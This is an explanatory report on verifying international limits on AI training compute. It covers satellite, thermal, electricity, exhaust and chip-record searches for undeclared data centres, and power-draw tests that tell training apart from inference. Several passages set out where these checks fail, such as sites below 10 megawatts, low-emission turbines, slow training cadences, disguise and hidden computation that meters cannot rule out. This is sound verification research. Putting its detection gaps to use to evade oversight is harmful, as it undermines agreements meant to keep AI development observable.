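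MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training addresses part of the problem. But using 10^23 FLOP over 90 days takes only 32 H100s and 42 kilowatts, far too little to detect from outside. Only monitoring known chips could enforce the limit, and that monitoring would need to distinguish training from inference, perhaps by their power patterns.

Some recent proposals do not use the single training run as the unit of oversight. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define every use of compute that makes AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, and they ignore anything that needs little compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they divide their compute and an independent auditor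 to check. In their example, 64 per cent goes to research that improves capabilities and 19 per cent to customers, and the company trains on 2 per cent of that customer work. A cap on the research share would apply however the company divided that compute into runs. This could work well for companies that disclose their compute use, but it would not help find an undeclared data centre.

Kaplan also discusses a limit on pre-training loss, which measures how poorly the raw model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed this limit the month before. As training methods improve, the loss falls even if the compute stays the same, so this limit would stay useful longer than one in FLOP. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and monitors would need access to the model to measure the loss.

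### Compute as a warning

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to determine how dangerous they are. It recommends combining the filter with other measures and updating it regularly. A large run can then be a reason to ask questions even if the model turns out to be harmless.

This is a good argument for a monitoring system because the alternatives are harder to observe. Ansari adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that compute can be measured in a way that data and algorithms cannot. The disclosure about the Claude models weakens the link between a run's size and the model's capability, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with only a small cluster can run fewer experiments and so will usually find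 better methods more slowly.

Monitors could not, however, watch only the famous companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, though much of the rest may have nothing to do with training large models.

For sensors outside the building, the nearest equivalent of the one-kiloton explosion is probably an undeclared site above a certain power, such as 10 megawatts, that the system must find by a deadline. The FLOP limit would then apply to declared sites, where inspectors can count chips and examine records. Undeclared sites below 10 megawatts could still escape detection, but governments would know about that gap and would have to recalculate, perhaps every year, what a developer could train within it.

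## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Seismometers can detect a data centre only from nearby. Its cooling compressors and fans shake the ground slightly, and Koopmanschap and Barten class these vibrations as a way to confirm a suspicion about one building, because the sensors have to be close to it. To search a whole country, monitors would need signals they can collect over a wide area, and there are five main candidates.

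| Signal | What monitors measure | Who must cooperate | Innocent sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, substations | Nobody | Warehouses, factories, data centres without AI chips |
| Thermal infrared images | Warmth of roofs and cooling equipment | Nobody | Cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| Electricity records | Size and steadiness of a customer's demand | The utility and, in practice, its government | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, hospitals |
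| Exhaust from on-site generators | Nitrogen dioxide in the air | Nobody | Power stations, traffic, wildfires |
| Chip records | How many AI chips companies made, sold and installed | Chip makers, distributors and buyers | Small owners, chips in storage or in transit |

### Buildings and cooling equipment

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds and measures large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans on top sit on the roof or around the building, backup generators stand in rows beside it, and a substation connects the site to the grid. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking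 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify these features, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers some 9.6 million square kilometres, so buying images of the whole country once would cost at least $140 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels of 10 metres, which can show where someone has cleared land or put up a large building. Monitors could use these to decide where to buy sharper images.

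Large data centres open in stages over months or years, and satellites pass over the same sites repeatedly. Monitors might therefore find a data centre before its owner has trained anything there.

Photographs also allow a rough estimate of a site's size. Epoch AI uses the formula

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where IT power is the electricity that the computers and network equipment use, and the overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. From these details Epoch calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the flow of water stated in a permit implies about 212. The group expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes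 much larger errors. Epoch's first figure for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because the analysts had taken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Some AI data centres lack these features. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. Substations are often indoors in China, and the Federation of American Scientists found the same in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A search method calibrated on American sites might therefore do badly elsewhere.

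Satellite photographs also don't show which chips are inside a building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centres from others. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation's report replies that images still provide an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the report and the database are not fully independent. For a first search, though, monitors may only need to know that a building exists and roughly how big it is.

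Public records can help identify which data centres to examine first. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a program on sites with public evidence of AI hardware or AI work, then used it to rank other data centres by their infrastructure. Sites without such evidence were treated as unknown, since their owners may have disclosed nothing. The paper describes the result as a screen, which cannot confirm whether a given site is used for AI.

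### Why detection falls off below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten's lower limit for satellite detection, 10 megawatts or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, depends on cooling. A site of this size can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a strong clue that it is a data centre.

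A 1-megawatt data centre can use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind that about 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside, and a country can refuse to let them fly over it.

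Ten megawatts still corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites give about 800 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power.

Most of the evidence that satellite searches work at this size comes from one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They do not say how many larger sites the sample included or how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres.

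Both numbers matter. If a program finds all n sites in a sample, its true detection rate could still be as low as

0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That is 74 per cent for 10 sites and 90 per cent for 30. By the same reasoning, a program that misses four out of four could have a true detection rate of up to 53 per cent. Four misses suggest that small sites are harder to find, but say little about how much harder. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range.

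The method's usefulness for a national search could depend on its false alarm rate. If monitors ran the program on a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to examine 1,000 false alarms, possibly to find one or two undeclared data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that monitors could find. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. However, most searches that use commercial images look for much larger sites. The Federation's report concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch warns that it may be missing many below 100. The 10-megawatt limit is probably closer to the best that such a search could do than to what anyone now achieves across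 a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Deliberate concealment could defeat a search even for a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

### Heat

Thermal infrared cameras measure surface temperature. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stand out because its chips and cooling run day and night, which keeps its temperature fairly steady. They rate this method as highly feasible and think it could be ready within a year.

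There is plenty of heat to detect. A 10-megawatt data centre covering 2,000 square metres gives off

10,000 kilowatts ÷ 2,000 square metres = 5 kilowatts per square metre,

about five times the power of strong midday sunshine. Much of it leaves in warm air or water vapour, however, and only the part that warms roofs and equipment shows up clearly in the image.

According to the Pulitzer Center, 25 years of satellite images show a heat island at the Antel data centre in Pando, Uruguay. SatVu has photographed the heat from a Bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the town has a 700-megawatt mine belonging to Riot Platforms. People already knew where both sites were, so the images don't show how well a search by heat would find an unknown one.

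The Texas image also illustrates the main source of confusion, which is cryptocurrency mines. A mine is a building full of chips that run day and night, and from above its heat may look just like that of an AI data centre. Thermal images are more useful for checking whether a known building is operating, and Epoch sometimes uses ones taken by drones for this.

### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of electricity, and its demand changes little between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility meters record this difference, so a government can use electricity records to look for undeclared sites that companies run on its territory. The records are much less useful to a foreign monitor, because a government that is hiding a data centre can refuse to hand them over.

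A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 megawatts, but many innocent customers draw that much. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, with 70 per cent confidence. They thought this was probably an undercount, because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The number is presumably higher now, since much of the construction for AI came later. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use a lot of power around the clock.

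Smaller sites are even harder to pick out. Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of businesses in the United States alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitors can narrow the list of candidate sites by combining satellite images with electricity records, because the two are independent. A building that looks ordinary may still use a surprising amount of power. The argument is weaker for the sites that are hardest to tell apart from AI data centres, such as cryptocurrency mines. A mine has a steady load, gives off a lot of heat and needs cooling equipment, so it could raise a false alarm on several tests at once.

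The IDC's analysts have to start on new events every day, but monitors looking for data centres could reuse earlier identifications, because a smelter will usually still be a smelter the next year. Declared data centres would also drop off the list, leaving fewer alerts to handle. Cryptocurrency mines would need repeated checks, because several mining companies have converted sites to AI.

More detailed grid readings might distinguish AI from other steady loads. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector that uses grid operators' routine measurements to find moments when AI computers change their power use together. It recognised 52 per cent of the time windows that contained such an episode, with a false alarm rate of 20.8 per cent per window. If that rate applied to other customers, checking one window at each of 1,000 innocent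 sites would flag 208 of them. The detector was also not designed to search for unknown data centres.

### Exhaust from on-site generators

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers install gas turbines to start sooner. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure from the sunlight it absorbs. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in Epoch's database.

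Their main instrument was TEMPO, which observes North America every hour during daylight. They took the amount of nitrogen dioxide in the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines and subtracted the amount in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. They compared this difference with its value at the same hours on the same days in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the difference was higher by 1.10 × 10^15 molecules per square centimetre, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.66 × 10^15. The increase was about half the average amount over the site in the earlier years.

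None of the 15 other cities that TEMPO observed in the same scans showed a significant increase. A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, also recorded the rise, which was the most unusual at any of 656 urban locations in the United States in any year since 2020. The researchers then searched TEMPO data covering the contiguous United States without assuming where the sources were. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of this search, and whenever it ranked second, a wildfire in Colorado ranked first. This is strong evidence that satellites can find a very large, unannounced group of turbines.

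The first turbines arrived in August 2025, but the increase stayed small through March 2026, while total capacity was below 0.7 gigawatts. The signal became clear in the spring, as capacity reached 1.0 gigawatts in April and 1.5 in May. The delay was about eight months, mostly because the site was still growing. Even with all the turbines in place, the main result depended on four months of observations, and a 90-day training run would be over by then.

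Qiang and colleagues do not give a detection threshold, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They found that each additional 100 megawatts of turbines without catalytic controls, which remove most of the nitrogen oxides, raised the measurement by about 0.16 × 10^15. The April-to-July result had a margin of error of about 0.52 in the same units, so a source would need roughly

0.52 ÷ 0.16 × 100 = 325 megawatts

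of such turbines to stand out. The uncertainty in the 0.16 extends this from 200 megawatts to about a gigawatt. By the same calculation, turbines for a 10-megawatt data centre would produce a signal some 30 times too weak. Turbines with catalytic controls emit about a tenth as much, so a site that used only those could grow to several gigawatts before this method noticed it.

Satellite measurements also don't show what the turbines are for. Traffic, power stations and fires all produce nitrogen dioxide too. The researchers ruled out two nearby power stations by using their hourly emission reports, which showed that the stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. Monitors might have no such reports for another country. Planned gas-fired capacity for directly powering US data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. This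 signal will therefore probably become more common, but most of it will come from data centres that are already known.

### How much AI computing has a known location

Epoch's public database shows how much can be learned from open sources. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and by late November 2026 covered 99, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or about 159 megawatts each on average. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database included 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had put the share at 15 per cent.

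The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and looks for the largest ones first. The 46 per cent is also not an estimate of how often monitors would find an undeclared site, because the owner of such a site would try not to leave the information Epoch relies on. Epoch's searches usually start with a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch then uses permits and company documents to work out the details of each site.

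Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by chance while looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio. Monitors who systematically examined every industrial area might find more.

Open sources work much less well in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch's data, included 86 sites, only three of them Chinese. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted more than 250 AI data centres that Chinese organisations had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider sells intelligence on such matters and SCSP promotes American competitiveness, so both have reasons to emphasise China's growth. Their count also mixes large sites with small ones and finished sites with planned ones. Even so, the gap is large. An agreement between the United States and China would need the best coverage in China, where open sources provide the least.

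### Counting the chips

Monitors can add up the chips that manufacturers have made and try to trace where they went, instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips from chip makers' revenue, company statements, analysts' research and news reports. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Another 1.1 million belong to unspecified owners in China, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Concentrated ownership makes this accounting easier. According to Epoch, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

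Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could still contain up to that many. A million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts and could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Monitors would have a good chance of seeing a site that large from space, so chip accounting adds little at this scale. To rule out a site with 10,000 chips, monitors would have to account for all but one chip in every 2,000.

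Today's estimates are much less precise than that, and there are many innocent reasons for a gap. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were operating. Chips can take months to install after delivery. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so its sales figures may not show who finally received the hardware. The company that owns a chip may also rent it to somebody else, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use.

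Ownership records also do not give locations. *Geopolitics of AI* describes how Epoch AI has begun to estimate the number of chips in each country from customs and production data, but national totals do not show where the chips are. The estimates of Chinese ownership exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately in two ways. One starts from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other from the sellers and quantities on the Chinese resale market. Since smugglers must both obtain and resell every chip, the two results should be similar, and they do overlap substantially. However, smuggling estimates based on known cases depend heavily on assumptions about undetected ones.

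An agreement could make chip records much better. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips or their essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. With their cooperation, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden sites would then only have to cover chips made before the agreement began. Those chips would remain a concern for years, because a developer could keep training on them.

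## Recognising training in a data centre's power draw

Once monitors have found a data centre, they still have to establish whether its chips are training a model or answering requests. The site's power draw may help, because a large training run makes power rise and fall in a regular rhythm, often about once a second. A meter on the supply cable could record this rhythm, called the iteration cadence, without relying on the operator's reports. Researchers have so far tested the best-developed method for detecting it only on simulated data. Other tests have used real hardware, but only single chips or servers with up to eight chips.

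### Where the rhythm comes from

The chips in a training cluster have to exchange results before each new step, so they all calculate at the same time and then all wait. A chip draws much more power while calculating than while waiting, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step.

Meta has dealt with these swings on a 150-megawatt cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that when one job occupies most of a cluster, the swings can threaten grid stability and may damage equipment at the site. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s training together would make power draw jump by about 67 megawatts in every step.

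Inference lacks this shared rhythm. The software that serves a model usually works on many requests at once and can add or drop some at every step, so the workload keeps changing. New prompts arrive at random and cause brief peaks. Separate groups of chips serve different users without waiting for one another, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If 100 independent groups each fluctuate by one unit, the total fluctuates by about ten units, the square root of 100, whereas 100 groups training in step would fluctuate by 100 units. Power may still vary a great deal during inference, but the variation is spread over many frequencies.

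### How the detector works

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, turned this difference into a statistical test. They assume a meter that the operator cannot tamper with. The test chooses between an innocent hypothesis, in which the site runs the inference it declared, and one in which a large training run has replaced that inference. In both cases the main job has a 90 per cent share of the computers' peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10 per cent. Signs of training are therefore not enough to indicate a violation, because innocent sites also carry out small runs.

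The program examines five minutes of readings at a time. It first makes a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency and how this changes over time. To do this, it cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and divides the variation in each frame into frequency bins 0.0625 hertz (cycles per second) wide. It keeps only the 23 bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.

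From the spectrogram it makes a contrast map. For each bin in each frame, it calculates

contrast = ln(strength of the variation in this bin ÷ median strength in this frame).

A bin at the typical level has a contrast of 0, and a bin 20 times as strong has a contrast of about 3. The program compares bins only within the same frame, so a site that gradually gets busier does not look like a training run.

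The program then looks for the best path across the map, with one bin in each frame. The score of a path is

V = (sum of the contrasts along the path − λ × number of bins it moves) ÷ number of frames,

where λ, the penalty for changing frequency, is 1. A training cadence can speed up or slow down, but it usually does so gradually. The penalty lets a path follow such a drift while discouraging it from jumping between unrelated peaks. For example, a steady signal 20 times as strong as the typical level scores 3. If the same signal moved by one bin after every frame, its path would lose 35 points over the 36 frames, or about 1 per frame, and would still score 2.

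The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the 23³⁶ (about 10⁴⁹) possible paths without trying them all. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed this method of tracking a wandering signal from sonar and from gravitational-wave searches.

The program will find a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold. The researchers set it at about 0.91, the score that only 1 per cent of simulated innocent sites exceeded. To pass, a path must average about 2.5 times the typical level after penalties. One simulated recording of inference scored 0.73.

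### Detection rates in the simulations

When the operator was not trying to hide anything, the program detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs from a single five-minute window, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per window. It found every run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99 per cent at 0.8 Hz, and 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz, an extreme amount of drift.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried two simpler tests that look for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency. The better one detected 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady cadence, but only 59 per cent when the cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The other detected almost none at any drift. Steady cadences are probably rare in practice, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. Overheating or a congested network can slow a run by tens of per cent for anything from seconds to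 hours, and a 10 per cent slowdown shifts a 1 Hz cadence by 0.1 Hz.

The researchers also approximated the best possible test, which uses the exact average behaviour of sites with and without undeclared training runs. This approximation detected every run, so a better program could raise the detection rate on these data by at most four percentage points. Any serious weakness is probably in the data themselves.

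The 1 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 200 simulated innocent recordings, two of which were above the threshold. The true rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent. Since each site produces 288 windows a day, analysts could face about ten false alarms per site each day rather than three.

### The meter

The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to be quick. Detection stayed above 90 per cent with two or more readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second it fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second brought it down to 32 per cent, even with 20 readings a second. The share of a swing that survives averaging is

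|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|,

where f is the frequency of the swing and τ the averaging time. An average over half a second keeps 64 per cent of a once-a-second swing. An average over one second takes in the whole cycle, so the rise and the fall cancel completely.

Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter does not filter out fast variation before taking its readings. Recording a cycle properly takes more than two readings per cycle, so a cadence of 1.3 Hz shows up falsely as 0.7 Hz. The program still finds it because 0.7 Hz is also inside the search band. A meter that did filter would lose such a cadence, and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

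Existing equipment may be too slow. According to Ardestani and colleagues, Meta's systems read the power of critical equipment every one to three seconds, which is normal for managing a data centre but not fast enough for this test. Monitors would probably have to install their own meters.

The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter also affects detection. In the simulations, detection barely changed when this equipment suppressed half of the signal near the cadence, but fell to between 45 and 63 per cent when it suppressed 90 per cent or more around 1 Hz.

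### How realistic the simulations are

All these results come from computer-generated power traces. Nobody has yet tried the program on a meter at a working data centre.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of AI's effect on the grid, gives some support to the training half of the model. Its figures come from published measurements: an oscillation near 1 Hz, a calculating phase that fills 55 to 80 per cent of each step, and a drop in power of about 30 per cent while the chips exchange results. The simulated traces resemble public recordings, but Ko and Zhu could not check them in detail because companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret.

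The inference half is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues wrote it from published descriptions of how serving software works and have not compared it with real measurements. They deliberately made inference vary even more than training does within the search band. But the alarm threshold depends entirely on the innocent traces, so if real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false alarm rate could be much higher than 1 per cent.

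Many real runs may also be too slow for the detector. The simulated cadences all lay between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* describes measured swings with periods from one second to a few tens of seconds. A run whose steps take longer than about 3.3 seconds has a cadence below 0.3 Hz, the bottom of the search band. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a recording from a chip with a cycle of about 20 seconds, which is longer than one of the detector's frames. The detector might pick up the weaker variation that such slow cycles produce at multiples of their frequency, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. They point out that monitors could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. For now, the figure of 96 per cent applies only to runs with steps of roughly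 one or two seconds.

There is good evidence that the rhythm of AI training reaches the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the power company Dominion found a regular cycle of about 0.40 Hz in a year of high-speed grid measurements and at first mistook it for a stability problem. The review attributes swings of this kind to AI training.

### Tests on real chips

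Three studies measured real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe around the supply cables of a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the readings that chips report about themselves. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used an external probe, but to check whether a chip was doing what its operator had declared.

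| Study | Sensor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External probe, 10 million readings a second | One H200; 930 recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters, read once a second | Nine chip models; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from all other work; 3.06% false alarms, using 30-second windows |
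| Kimpson | External probe, 200,000 readings a second | One H200; 23.4 hours | Caught all 188 training episodes; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the 96 per cent from the simulations, because the sensors are much closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to variation faster than 34 cycles per second, so it does not record the once-a-second swing directly. The clearest sign of training in their recordings was a brief quiet period in each step, when the chip updates the model. The chip is quieter then because the update is limited mainly by how fast it can move data in and out of its memory.

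Their recordings covered 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and they tested the classifier on models it had not seen before. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they used only one reading in 256, so monitors could perhaps use cheaper equipment. However, the inference recordings included only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers.

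Rahman and Tajdari had the broadest sample, with hardware from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, on servers with up to eight chips. The counters include power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. A classifier that had learned from eight of the chip models recognised ordinary work on the ninth at least 99.8 per cent of the time. Learning from only one chip model was riskier, and classifiers that had seen only a consumer chip were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. Seismologists had a similar problem with their screening line, which they had calibrated on tests in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk.

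The false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would also be a bigger problem outside the laboratory if training were rarer there. In the study, 867 of the 1,404 runs were training, and 97 per cent of the classifier's alarms were correct. If only one window in a thousand contained training, only about 3 per cent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

A more basic difficulty is that the operator's own software reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents anyone from forging the readings or replacing them on the way to the monitor. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to attach and guard it, and nobody has shown that one probe can cover several chips at once.

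### Comparing a chip with its declaration

In Kimpson's November study, the program learned only from recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It was given no examples of training. This method suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, because the monitor would not need examples of every possible violation. However, an alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. In the study, the program was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work.

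The 188 training episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes and took place during declared inference. The median delay before an alarm was three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and Kimpson counted those episodes as detected.

The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a busy server, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generating answers for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred while it was generating answers, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate of six an hour. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

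The method depends on good reference recordings. When the recordings covered only the generation of answers, the program was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle, a fault that is easy to notice. Another version used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold, but the program did not learn from them. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it would have appeared to be working. Including training in the reference recordings can have the same effect. Kimpson therefore recommends that monitors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly check that the program still reacts to known training.

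Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. Although both laboratories used the same type of chip and probe, one classifier labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 per cent of cases, but it missed every window of a training run that the first had caught. An accuracy of 97 per cent in one study therefore does not guarantee similar accuracy in another.

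In the simulations and on real chips alike, deliberate disguise lowered some detection rates, and it can cost the developer extra computation.

### How much computation took place

The path-tracking program can show that a run is under way, but not how large it is. This is a serious gap, because most proposals set their limits by size, and a site may have permission for small runs. Total energy might seem a natural way to measure size, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how far this can go. Over any period,

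energy = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead,

but a meter records only the total. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the precision of the numbers, and some from the numbers themselves. The same electricity bill can therefore pay for very different amounts of computation.

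The researchers calculated how much undeclared work a meter might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because less precise operations run faster. Real hardware may not be able to reach this upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a case that hid 0.41 times the machine's capacity at the declared precision. The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, which included the right to repeat the declared work and measure it.

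Even that leaves room for a lot of computation at a large site. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the hidden work could reach

0.059 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

several times the European Union's threshold. Power measurements can tell monitors that something needs explaining, but for the size of a run they would need records or inspections.

### Loads that move together across sites

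*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, the grid study with a detection rate of 52.0 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20.8 per cent per window, uses a program that looks for episodes in which the loads at several substations rise and fall together, because these make it harder for grid operators to plan their reserves. The program does not try to recognise training at a single site, so one data centre training on its own would not count as an episode, however large it was.

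The program calculates how much of the variation at all the substations follows one common pattern. For N substations that vary equally, with the same correlation ρ between each pair, this share is

(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N.

With three substations, the measure ranges from one-third, if they are independent, to 1, if they move in perfect unison. In the test, cooling equipment with a similar cycle at all three sites raised the usual value to 0.52, which made real episodes harder to see.

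The test ran on a simulated grid for 800 seconds. The program correctly flagged about 53 of the 102 windows with an episode, and wrongly flagged about 139 of the 668 without one. It caught five of the 13 episodes and mostly missed the shortest ones. The program used one reading per second, which is common on power grids but too slow for the path-tracking method. With far fewer false alarms, the approach might still be useful if a developer split a run between data centres, since no meter at a single site would show that the parts belonged together.

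### Innocent loads that look like training

The path-tracking program detects a regular cycle in the power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

- a program that goes through every step of training and then throws the result away
- a program that calculates how a model should change but never changes it
- software unrelated to AI that repeats a similar cycle
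- a power controller that switches back and forth at about 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

On these recordings, three classifiers that used more information than the path score alone each labelled all five loads as training at least 97 per cent of the time. More computation or a faster meter would not solve this, because any program that uses only power data will give the same answer for two loads with the same power pattern.

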